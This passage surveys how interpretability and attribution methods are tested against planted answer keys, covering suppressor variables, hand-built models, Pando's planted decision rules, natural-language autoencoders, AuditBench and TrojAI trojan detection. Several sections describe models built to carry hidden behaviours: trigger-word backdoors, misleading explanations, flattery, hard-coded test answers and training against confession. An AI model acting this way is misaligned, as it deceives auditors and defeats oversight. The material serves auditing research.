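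Haufe and colleagues described the problem in 2014. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), by Wilming, Haufe and colleagues, considers both kinds of key and chooses the one from the data. It argues that people often read attributions as showing how the inputs relate to the outcome, so an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adopts the same definition and explains why x₂ is useful anyway. Since x₁ depends on both the signal and the noise, x₂ becomes informative once x₁ is known. Someone who sees only x₁ = 4 can't tell how much of it is signal, but they can if they also see x₂ = 3.

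According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), various popular attribution methods systematically give suppressors non-zero scores, though for Shapley values this may depend on how one defines the model's output when some inputs are missing. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) describes two options. The interventional option fills in a missing input without regard to the others and is "true to the model", while the observational option fills in values that usually accompany the known inputs and is "true to the data".

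In the example, suppose that s and d are independent and have the same distribution, centered on zero. If s = 1 and d = 3, then x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3 and the output is 1.

| Order | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | x₁ adds 4, then x₂ adds −3 | x₁ adds 2, then x₂ adds −1 |
| x₂ first | x₂ adds −3, then x₁ adds 4 | x₂ adds 0, then x₁ adds 1 |
| Shapley values of x₁, x₂ | 4, −3 | 1.5, −0.5 |

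In the observational column, the expected noise given x₁ = 4 is 2, so the expected output is also 2. Even this version gives x₂ a nonzero score, so a method can be "true to the data" in this sense and still disagree with Wilming and Haufe's key.

There are two objections to using the data key to judge methods that explain a model. The first is that some inputs are informative only in combination, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out. If the label is the XOR of two random bits, neither bit alone is associated with it, so a strict reading of the definition would make both unimportant. The second is that the same model can have different data keys. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and the label is their difference, the best model is again x₁ − x₂, but now the data key lists both inputs. A method that looks only at the model must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one.

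The data key lists the inputs that are related to the outcome, which is what a biologist looking for genes linked to a disease needs. Someone asking why a model refused a loan needs the model key, which lists the inputs the output depends on. The model key is also the right one for testing claims about how a network works. But Wilming and Haufe's warning still applies to anyone trying to learn about the world with a method that passed such a test.

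### Building the model by hand

One way to get a model key is to set the weights by hand. In the main AttributionLab task, an image contains patches of four colours on a dark grey background, and the network must identify the colour with the most pixels. Its first layers detect exact colour values. To detect the value 5, for example, one unit outputs 1 for whole numbers above 4, another outputs 1 for those above 5, and the network subtracts the second output from the first. Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, identify a colour, and later layers count its pixels. The key therefore assigns +1 to each pixel of the winning colour, −1 to each pixel of another patch colour, and 0 to each background pixel.

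Zhang and colleagues count an F1 of at least 0.5 as a pass.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Passes if the scorer ignores signs, fails on positive or negative pixels alone |
| LIME | Passes with two ways of dividing the image into regions, fails with a third |
| IG and occlusion | Pass only when the baseline is the true background colour |
| GradCAM | Passes on positive pixels, against a blurred key |

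IG failed with a black baseline, although black looks almost the same as the true background of (20, 20, 20) on a scale from 0 to 255. The designers made the network respond unpredictably to any colour that was neither a patch colour nor the background, to imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs. This result is a warning about using IG on real networks, where nobody knows the correct baseline.

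Zhang and colleagues also used their key to test insertion and deletion, the proxy scores that add or remove inputs in order of claimed importance. They report that the key's ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.02 with the ranking by insertion and 0.47 with the ranking by deletion, although the ranks printed in the paper's appendix give −0.36 and −0.19. When they turned off the unpredictable responses, the reported correlations rose to 0.42 and 0.61. With only eight methods, these correlations are imprecise. But on a simpler task where the replacement pixels had the true background colour, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.98, so the replacement value probably matters a great deal, as it does for circuits.

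In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built smaller models that each isolate one kind of behaviour, much as a programmer tests one function at a time. In one model, some inputs cancel the effect of others. In another, an input that is 0 or 1 switches the weight of a second input. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data and scored them against the same answer key. The table shows mean squared error, so lower is better.

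| Method | Cancelling, hand-built | Cancelling, trained | Switching, hand-built | Switching, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Input × gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| IG | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |

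On the cancelling task, the gradient-based methods have lower errors on the trained networks than on the hand-built model, even though the trained networks only approximate the function that the key describes. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hand-built model cancels an input by pushing hidden units to zero, where the gradient vanishes, while a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units. If so, the error of 0.175 partly reflects how the planter happened to write the model. The main drawback of building models by hand is therefore that their internals are unrealistic, as with compiled transformers.

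The answer key also depends partly on convention. Lee and colleagues derived it by setting inputs to a baseline, usually 0, which favours methods that use the same baseline. There is no single correct way to divide credit between an input and the switch that changes its weight, so some of the Shapley error on the switching task may come from defining credit differently.

Hand-built models are very useful for exposing software errors. On a model with some irrelevant inputs, the implementation of DeepLIFT in Captum, a widely used library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the library applied in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to zero.

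Building a language model by hand is impractical, so Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears. They made two versions, one of which responds to the trigger more reliably. On the more reliable version, removing one word at a time scored a perfect 1.00 at locating the trigger, Shapley value sampling scored 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and IG 0.04. On the less reliable version, the best score was 0.08. The methods ranked in the same order on both, but anyone who had tested only the less reliable version might have concluded that all five methods were useless.

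### Removing the shortcuts from the data

Another option is to keep ordinary training but make every known shortcut useless. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed six kinds of shape on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test images used backgrounds not in the training set. Four networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy on the test images, so they can't have relied on links between background and class.

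Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that highlighting the background is "definitely an error". This is true by the data key, but it doesn't follow that it is true for the model. A background with no association with the class could be a suppressor, and a network may well need the pixels around a shape to find its outline. It may also ignore most of the pixels inside the shape. Domeniconi and colleagues assume that the networks' decision regions match the planted shapes, which is reasonable as a first approximation, but they don't test it.

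They used this key mainly to compare proxy scores. Average Drop, a popular score that measures how much a network's confidence falls when it is given only the highlighted regions, had the lowest correlation with the key. A map with the value 0.5 at almost every pixel did about as well on Average Drop as real attribution maps.

Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, three gradient-based methods placed 94 to 96 per cent of their attribution inside the shape for a convolutional network, but only 68 to 71 per cent for a vision transformer. These results can't show whether the methods work worse on transformers or the transformer really uses the background more, so the assumption that the model relies on the shape needs a separate test.

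### Testing what the trained model depends on

In a simple test, the planter replaces a planted part with the corresponding part from an example of another class. The prediction should change, but it should stay the same if the planter replaces anything else. In the suppressor example, this test would show that the model depends on x₂. If the model fails, the planter can correct the answer key or retrain the model, perhaps with a version of the strict training used for the InterpBench circuits.

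Researchers can also derive the whole key from the trained model. Liu and colleagues do this by computing exact Shapley values, which they can do because they generated the data and know how the inputs vary together. On a network whose inputs had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the correlation with the exact values was 0.93 for SHAPR (a version of SHAP for dependent inputs), 0.81 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. L2X and breakDown did no better than random scores. SHAPR's lead is unsurprising, because it was built for such inputs and the key uses the observational option.

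Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take the key from interventions. They start from FunnyBirds, an earlier set of artificial bird images in which the combination of beak, wings and other parts determines the class. The importance of part j is

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

where f is the trained model's output. Removing parts would normally produce images that the model has never seen, so the training data also include birds with missing parts. Because the key comes from the model's own behaviour, it remains valid when the model is inaccurate. One of their models has an F1 of only 0.63.

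The framework extends this idea from colour images to silhouettes, time series and tabular data. Each time series records the distance from the bird's centre to each point on its outline, so removing a wing changes a stretch of the series. The tabular data have three inputs with 101 values each, and the intervention lowers one input by one step. The table shows similarity, the overlap between a method's scores and the key, where 1 is a perfect match.

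| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| IG | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

The ranking of methods on silhouettes depends on the measure. LIME has the lowest similarity but separates relevant from irrelevant pixels best, with an AUC of 0.93, while the three gradient-based methods are close to chance at 0.50 to 0.56. KernelSHAP probably failed on time series because its settings made it treat up to 1,251 time steps as separate inputs.

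Gradient's score of 0.980 on tables is nearly guaranteed, because the answer key is made by lowering an input by one small step and recording the change, which is almost the definition of a gradient. IG and DeepLIFT instead explain the difference from a baseline of zero, so they can do that correctly and still score badly. For example, in the function x₁ + x₂² at x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, a step of 0.01 gives x₁ about 63 per cent of the importance, and the gradient gives it 62.5 per cent. IG from zero gives it 90 per cent, because x₁ contributes 0.8 to the output and x₂ only 0.09. Both answers are correct, but IG's similarity to the one-step key would be only 0.73.

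Removing one part at a time also misses redundancy, as the first version of the strict loss did. If a model can recognise a bird by either its beak or its wings, both parts score zero in the key. The six parts of a FunnyBirds image can be kept or removed in only 64 combinations, so testing them all would be easy.

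## Planting decision rules in language models

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can state reasons for its answers. This makes a test with a planted answer harder to design, because an investigator may learn that answer by asking the model instead of looking inside it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *Pando* around this problem. They plant a rule for yes-or-no decisions in a small language model and measure whether tools that read the model's internals help an investigator predict its decisions.

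### From a decision tree to trained weights

In one of Pando's three scenarios, the model decides whether to buy a car described by ten fields. Five fields have two possible values each: brand (Toyota or BMW), colour, drivetrain, interior and condition. The other five are numbers: year, horsepower, miles per gallon, seats and price. The remaining two scenarios, choosing a film and judging whether a request breaks a safety policy, have the same layout.

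The planted rule is a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. For depth d, Zhong and colleagues pick d fields at random and build a tree that asks about all of them on every path. They split numeric fields near the median and choose the final answers so that 40 to 60 per cent are "yes". A tree of depth 1 might be "buy if the car does 32 mpg or less". A tree of depth 2 might be "buy a used car if it costs less than $40,000 and a new one if it costs more than $60,000".

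They then fine-tune the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 2B on the rule, which means that they continue its training on new examples. This training adjusts a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed. Each of the 100,000 examples describes a car in one of about 1,000 wordings and gives the rule's answer. The test uses a wording that never occurs in training.

Training the rule into the weights takes much more work than writing it into the prompt, but it keeps the words of the rule out of the input. If the rule were in the prompt, a tool could succeed just by detecting those words. For example, an SAE latent that responds to "32 miles per gallon" in the instructions would seem to reveal the rule without showing anything about what the model had learned. When the rule is in the weights, the input is the same list of ten fields whatever the rule is, so a tool has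 to detect how the model uses them.

Training can fail, so Zhong and colleagues keep only models that get more than 95 per cent of held-out cases right. About nine in ten pass. They then change each field 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and count the model's decision as depending on that field if the answer changes more than 1 per cent of the time. This test recovers the fields in the planted trees, so the answer key describes the model as well as its training data. The key covers only which inputs matter and how, since nobody claims that the network works through the tree's questions in order.

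### Predicting ninety decisions from ten

For each model, Zhong and colleagues collect 100 cases on which it follows its rule. The investigator, GPT-5.1, receives ten of them, chosen at random, with the model's answers. It sometimes also receives one tool's output on the same ten cases. It then proposes a rule to explain the model's answers, and GPT-4.1 applies this rule to the other 90 cases. The main score is the share of these 90 predictions that match the model's answers. A second score, field F1, compares the fields named in the investigator's rule with the fields that the decision depends on.

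Zhong and colleagues print two examples from an investigator that also received importance scores for the fields. In the first, the model answered "yes" for four cars that did between 25 and 30 mpg and "no" for six that did 35 or more. The investigator proposed the rule "yes if the car does 32 mpg or less", which correctly predicted 97 per cent of the model's other decisions. A few errors were likely, because the ten cases don't show where the cutoff lies between 30 and 35.

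In the second example, the true rule used colour, horsepower and drivetrain. The investigator's rule, to buy white cars with front-wheel drive, left out horsepower and got 75 per cent of the decisions right. Deep trees are hard to recover from so few cases, because a tree of depth 4 has 16 endpoints and ten random cars would reach only about eight of them on average.

### The elicitation confounder

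Suppose an investigator has an interpretability tool and can also chat with the model. If the model will write "because it does 30 mpg" when someone asks for its reasons, the investigator can find the rule through good questioning. A researcher who sees only the final score might give the credit to the tool. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, elicitation being the practice of drawing information out of a model with prompts. They control it by fixing the ten cases and training models under three conditions:

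- **Faithful explanations.** The model learns to follow its answer with the true reason, such as "yes, because the mpg is 32 or less".
- **Absent explanations.** The model learns only to answer "yes" or "no".
- **Misleading explanations.** The model learns to give a reason from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one. A model that decides by mpg might write "yes, because the colour is black".

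There are 20 models for each combination of condition, scenario and depth (from 1 to 4), or 720 in total. To obtain a reason, Zhong and colleagues prefill the start of the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let the model continue. In the second condition, the continuation is usually empty or made up.

The paper also gives an upper limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be the ten cases with their answers, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has the listed information as well as X. Then

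0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the ten cases, the explanation and the new case.

The proof is short. The best predictor always picks the likelier answer, so if "yes" has probability p, it is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. The tool's output can help only by changing p, and the gain in accuracy is at most the average size of that change. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits the change to the square root of half the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. The average of this divergence is the mutual information. (Averaging before taking the square root can only make the limit larger.)

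If the explanation already gives the whole rule, the mutual information is zero and no tool can improve on it. In other cases the limit is too loose to predict the size of the gain. A gain of five percentage points requires only 0.005 nats of information (a unit based on natural logarithms), while a yes-or-no answer can hold up to 0.69 nats.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that any improvement from a tool must come from information beyond the ten cases and the explanation. This would be true if GPT-5.1 made the best possible use of the cases and the explanation, but it may not. A tool could also raise GPT-5.1's accuracy by pointing out a pattern already visible in the ten cases.

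### What each tool added

The tools fall into four families:

- **Gradients.** The plain version applies ordinary gradient attribution to the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Relevance patching (RelP) changes the rules for passing the gradient back through the layers.
- **Direct readouts.** The logit lens applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, which turns them into predicted words. Token similarity looks for the words whose vectors are closest to an activation.
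- **SAEs.** The investigator gets a list of the latents with the largest gradient-based scores and a written description of each.
- **Circuit tracing.** The investigator gets a graph of the features that lead from the input to the answer, with the strength of each connection.

The table shows averages over all depths and scenarios, with 90 per cent confidence intervals. The last column is for models with absent explanations.

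| Information added to the ten cases | Accuracy, absent (%) | Accuracy, faithful (%) | Accuracy, misleading (%) | Field F1, absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 61.6 ± 3.9 |
| Prefilled explanation | 76.4 ± 2.3 | 81.8 ± 2.0 | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 65.7 ± 3.8 |
| RelP | 79.7 ± 2.1 | 79.4 ± 2.0 | 78.7 ± 2.1 | 78.4 ± 2.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 ± 2.2 | 75.8 ± 2.2 | 77.6 ± 2.2 | 73.6 ± 3.1 |
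| Logit lens | 74.6 ± 2.3 | 72.8 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.2 | 62.1 ± 4.0 |
| Token similarity | 74.6 ± 2.3 | 73.5 ± 2.3 | 75.1 ± 2.3 | 62.4 ± 3.9 |
| SAE | 74.9 ± 2.3 | 72.0 ± 2.3 | 74.9 ± 2.2 | 63.2 ± 3.8 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 ± 2.4 | 70.7 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.3 | 60.2 ± 4.0 |

(On their project page, Zhong and colleagues give higher accuracies, such as 81.7 per cent for RelP with absent explanations. These match the paper's figures if one counts the ten cases already shown as correct predictions.)

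RelP improved accuracy by 3.7 to 6.4 points, and plain gradients improved it by 2.6 to 2.9. The other four tools changed it by between −2.3 and +0.5 points. Mixing easy and hard trees probably accounts for much of the intervals' width. Every method was tested on the same models and cases, so paired comparisons would be more precise.

RelP's advantage depended on how much of the rule the investigator could not work out from the ten cases. For models with absent explanations, it raised accuracy from 83.9 to 90.4 per cent at depth 2, but only from 57.2 to 60.8 per cent at depth 4. At depth 4 it still helped the investigator name the right fields, raising field F1 from 34.0 to 56.7 per cent, but predicting the decisions also requires the cutoffs and the answer at each endpoint. When the investigator saw three cases instead of ten, RelP's lead in accuracy was about 10 points for models with absent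 or misleading explanations.

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were faithful. When the explanations were misleading, it worked slightly worse than using the ten cases alone. But the investigators with tools did not see the explanations, so the experiment compares RelP with a faithful explanation and doesn't measure how much RelP would add to one, which is what the formula limits.

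To see why gradients did better, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that several tools gave to the five two-valued fields in 80 car models. After adjusting for the field's identity and value, whether the field was in the rule explained 56 per cent of the variation in RelP's scores, 19 per cent in plain gradient scores, and at most 2.3 per cent in SAE and logit-lens scores. The field's identity explained 47 per cent of the variation in logit-lens scores, so the logit lens tends to favour the same fields in every car model, whatever the rule is.

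Pando suits gradient methods because each field is a separate piece of text in the input. The SAEs also came from earlier work on Gemma, before these rules were trained into it, so the result is better evidence about reusing existing SAEs than about SAEs in general. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in real audits. That seems too strong for SAEs and the logit lens, which people often use to look for concepts not written in the input. The way the test models are trained also matters. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the car models by another method and found that the logit lens's success changed.

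An automated search did not find a much better tool. A coding agent tried 78 versions of the investigator over about 25 hours, starting from one that combined gradients with prefilling. On the car models with absent explanations, the best version reached 82.7 per cent and RelP reached 80.7 per cent, with overlapping intervals.

### A baseline that knows the family of rules

Another comparison, the tree-voting baseline, shows how much someone can learn from the ten cases if they know that the rule is a decision tree. It generates 200,000 random trees of depths 1 to 4, discards every tree that gets any of the ten cases wrong, and has the remaining trees vote on each new case. It uses no language model and does not read the test model's activations or explanations.

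Tree voting reached 77.1 ± 2.2 per cent with absent explanations, 76.3 ± 2.2 with faithful ones and 78.5 ± 2.1 with misleading ones. It beat GPT-5.1 working from the ten cases alone by 2.1 to 3.5 points, so GPT-5.1 did not make the best possible use of those cases. Tree voting did about as well as plain gradients. RelP beat it by 2.6 points with absent explanations, 3.1 with faithful ones and only 0.2 with misleading ones.

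Part of the accuracy gained from a tool could therefore come from helping GPT-5.1 to reason. There is better evidence that RelP provides new information about which fields matter, because its field F1 with absent explanations was 78.4 per cent, well above tree voting's 68.0. The comparison also puts RelP at a disadvantage, because tree voting is given the family of rules, which is part of the answer key and which a real auditor would not have. A fairer test would give the same hint to the investigators with tools and measure how much of their advantage remains.

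### Descriptions that pass a test but are false

Some interpretability methods produce findings in ordinary sentences. One of these, the natural-language autoencoder, uses a verbaliser network to turn an activation into a description and a reconstructor network to turn the description back into an activation. Developers train the pair to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, and users often take a close match as a sign that the description is faithful.

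Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this with known content. In the main version, he generated short stories by filling five slots in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He trained a small language model on 120,000 stories and recorded its activation between the third and fourth slots. The answer key lists the words used in each story. It also shows which claims the activation can't support, such as a claim about the activity, which the model has not yet read.

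Dingeto scores reconstruction on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. To see whether the score depends on a particular claim, he changes only that claim and measures the drop,

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with claim c changed)

where z is the description and r its score. He calls the claim grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold, 0.05 in the example below. A claim can be grounded without being true.

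In one story, the true words for the first three slots were Mia, forest and compass. In the description, Mia was at the market with a mirror and later painted. The description scored 0.94. Changing "market" lowered the score by 0.10, "mirror" by 0.11 and "paint" by 0.14, while changing the true claim, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstruction therefore depended mainly on false words, including one for an activity that came after the recorded activation.

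This can happen because training rewards the match, not the truth of the words. If the verbaliser always writes "market" for a forest, and the reconstructor learns to turn "market" back into the activation for a forest, training does not penalise the pair. Dingeto calls such a convention a private code, and found private codes in all five runs of standard training, across this scenario and a second one about a marketplace. In the affected slots, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points.

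He confirmed that the codes were private by swapping in a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions. The share of claims in the coded slots that were grounded fell from between 53 and 89 per cent to between 8 and 23 per cent. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not simply due to a weaker reconstructor.

A released verbaliser for Qwen 2.5 7B, a much larger model, produced descriptions that scored 0.84, but Dingeto could show that the reconstruction depended on only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims. Paraphrasing a description preserved 89 per cent of its score, while hiding the content words preserved only 4 per cent, so the score seems to reflect the general meaning of the text. The 2 per cent is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Many of the missing details also seemed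 to be absent from the activation itself, so the result is not evidence of a private code.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the language model so that a simple classifier can read chosen facts from its activations. The private codes then disappeared in all five small-model runs. On Pythia-160M, a pretrained model, the remedy raised the share of true words in the descriptions from 6 per cent to about 45 per cent. But it works only for facts chosen in advance and requires training the model further. To test an existing verbaliser, it is more useful to check each claim against the key and use an independent reconstructor.

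### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

Pando's rules are simple enough to write down exactly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours that are closer to what an auditor might worry about. They include always flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and writing code that passes a set of tests by hard-coding the expected answers.

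The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. They trained one version on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and another on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of these models confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers then trained them not to, using either supervised training on replies with the confession removed or KTO, a method that also penalises examples of confessing. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions give 56 models. All of them show their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama, although some still confess occasionally.

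The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and use one additional tool, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counts the attempt as a success if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this audit 16 times for each model and tool, which they could not have done with human teams, since people can't repeat a blind audit once they know the answer.

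| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, many prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, and user sampling has it write the user's next message. Neither uses the model's internals. In the versions with many prompts, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the tool returns all the replies. The large difference from the single-prompt versions arose partly because the investigator never used single-prompt text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

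Five tools that read or change activations helped on some models: SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering (adding a direction to the activations to change the model's replies) and activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations). On models trained on documents and then given supervised training against confession, the tools had an average success rate of 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. One of them, honesty steering, was about 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four averaged about 51 per cent. On models trained on conversations and given the same training against confession, the five tools made almost no difference. On KTO models, they lowered success by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations.

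Text completion with many prompts depended even more on the planting method. It succeeded 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. Given its overall rate of 58.0 per cent, it must have averaged only about 31 per cent on the models trained on conversations. The document-trained models had learned their behaviours from raw text, which probably made those behaviours easier to find with a tool that prompts for raw text. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also leave traces that make a planted behaviour easier to find than a natural one. *The Model Organism Lottery*, another study of planted behaviours, argues that interpretability results "strongly" depend on the training method.

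Zhong and colleagues object that AuditBench doesn't control what the model will explain or limit the number of questions, so the elicitation confounder remains. The comparison between tools was also uneven, because the many-prompt tools could generate new inputs on any subject the investigator suggested, while the SAE, logit-lens and activation-oracle tools returned results for the same 50 general prompts. AuditBench can show which of these tools was most useful to this investigator, but not whether a model's activations contain more evidence than its replies.

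Useful evidence did not always lead the investigator to the right answer. On document-trained models that oppose AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With an SAE, which pointed it towards AI governance, it succeeded in 8 of 16. On a model that hard-codes test answers, the SAE found features related to programming problems, but the investigator still asked generic coding questions. Honesty steering often made models admit to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

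A tool may also score poorly because of its implementation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gave the AuditBench investigator a new honesty-steering tool, with different training examples and a different way of applying the direction. On the document-trained models, the investigator succeeded 83 to 91 per cent of the time with the new tool, 35 to 39 per cent with the original steering tool, and 42 to 44 per cent with no steering. Text completion with many prompts did about as well as the new tool on the same groups. The paper reports no result for the models trained on conversations, where most of the original tools had failed to help.

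## Keeping the answer key out of the method's reach

A developer can benefit from an answer key without seeing it. One who tries ten settings and keeps the one with the best score has used the key to choose. The scorer therefore has to keep the key hidden and also limit how developers use the scores to adjust the method.

### What the method gets and what the scorer keeps

As a rule, the method should get whatever its users would have for a real network, and the scorer should keep the rest.

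| Planted answer | The method may get | The scorer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Weights, activations, sample inputs | Circuit labels, the program or causal graph, test inputs |
| Features | Activations | Directions, strengths, number of features, generator seed |
| Important inputs | The trained model, the inputs to explain | Labels for the inputs that matter, the code that made the data |
| Decision rule | Weights, a few cases with the model's answers | The rule, the other cases |

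Features are the one row without weights, because a synthetic encoder's weights are the planted directions themselves.

The generator's seed needs as much protection as the key, because anyone with the code and the seed can recreate the planted directions. Programmers often use 0 or 42, which are easy to guess. A long random seed, used only once, is safer. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kaggle contest whose organisers had shuffled two of its five data sets with the same seed. Teams found that applying the order of one set to the other improved their scores. In another contest, on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the hidden test data.

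Sculley and colleagues recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model. Most planted tests don't need a rule this strict, since a test object may reveal little without its key. But a scorer who asks a hosted language model to grade answers also sends it the key, which could end up in a later model's training data.

### Published labels

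InterpBench has the simplest arrangement. Gupta and colleagues publish the models with their circuits and trust developers not to use the labels. Anyone can score a method on their own computer, or check the labels and notice a circuit node that has no measurable effect.

Nobody can verify whether developers used published labels to tune their method. Developers who report a good AUROC on the 16 main models may have settled on their threshold after looking at all 16, and they may not remember how much those scores influenced them. Tan and colleagues reduced this risk by using only the 25 training models to choose among their 46 versions. Published labels work well for debugging and for comparisons like this one, but a small lead on them is weak evidence that one method is better.

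### A private test set behind a portal

MIB keeps some of its test cases private. Mueller and colleagues divide each task's examples into four splits.

| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Multiple choice about colours | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 4,920 | 4,920 |
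| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 2,484 | 2,484 |
| School science, easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| School science, hard | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

Developers look for circuits on the training split and tune their settings on the validation split. They can check progress quickly on the public test set, while the private test set is meant for deciding which method is best. For indirect object identification, the private set uses names and objects that appear in none of the public splits, so a circuit that works only for familiar names should score worse on it.

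Developers run their methods themselves and upload the results through a submission portal. For circuits, they upload either an importance score for every component or edge, or nine circuits of different sizes. In a second track, they identify where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition, and upload the location and a reversible function that turns the activations into features. Uploading results is much easier than uploading a working program, but it also lets developers inspect a circuit and adjust it by hand before submitting it.

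The private set hides only prompts. Mueller and colleagues score the four pretrained language models in MIB on faithfulness because these models have no true circuit to compare against. Only the small model that they trained in the style of InterpBench has a real circuit key. Its AUROC compares the uploaded edge scores directly with that key and doesn't use any prompts, so the test is blind only if the key's list of edges is kept secret.

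On indirect object identification in GPT-2, the public and private CMD scores differed by at most 0.02 for random circuits, edge activation patching and three versions of EAP, so the two sets seem about equally hard. But these methods were the benchmark's own baselines, and nobody had repeatedly tuned them to improve their leaderboard scores. The results therefore don't show whether the private set would detect that kind of tuning.

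### Running submitted code on hidden models

Sequestering goes further by keeping the test models themselves on the scorer's machines. TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme that began in 2020, tested ways of detecting trojans. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. The programme's testers made 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*). In the detection rounds, the answer key was a yes or no for each model.

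Each team packaged its detector with all the software it needed and sent it to NIST, the US standards institute. NIST ran the detector on hidden models, inside a virtual machine with no network connection, and returned the scores. The testers had considered sending out the models without the key, but teams could then have examined them by hand, and the testers wanted to measure automated detectors rather than the teams' ingenuity.

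This arrangement takes a lot of work because research code often needs its author nearby to restart it, while a submission has to run unattended on an unfamiliar machine. NIST set up a separate server with a few public models so that teams could find such problems quickly. The lack of a network connection also rules out any method that calls a hosted language model. Even on an isolated machine, a program could write what it finds inside the hidden models to a log file, so the scorer should return little more than the score.

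The hidden models exposed overfitting. In the fourth round, one team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the released training models and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the training models but well enough on the hidden ones to meet the round's target, so ranking the submissions by their results on the training models would have favored the earlier three.

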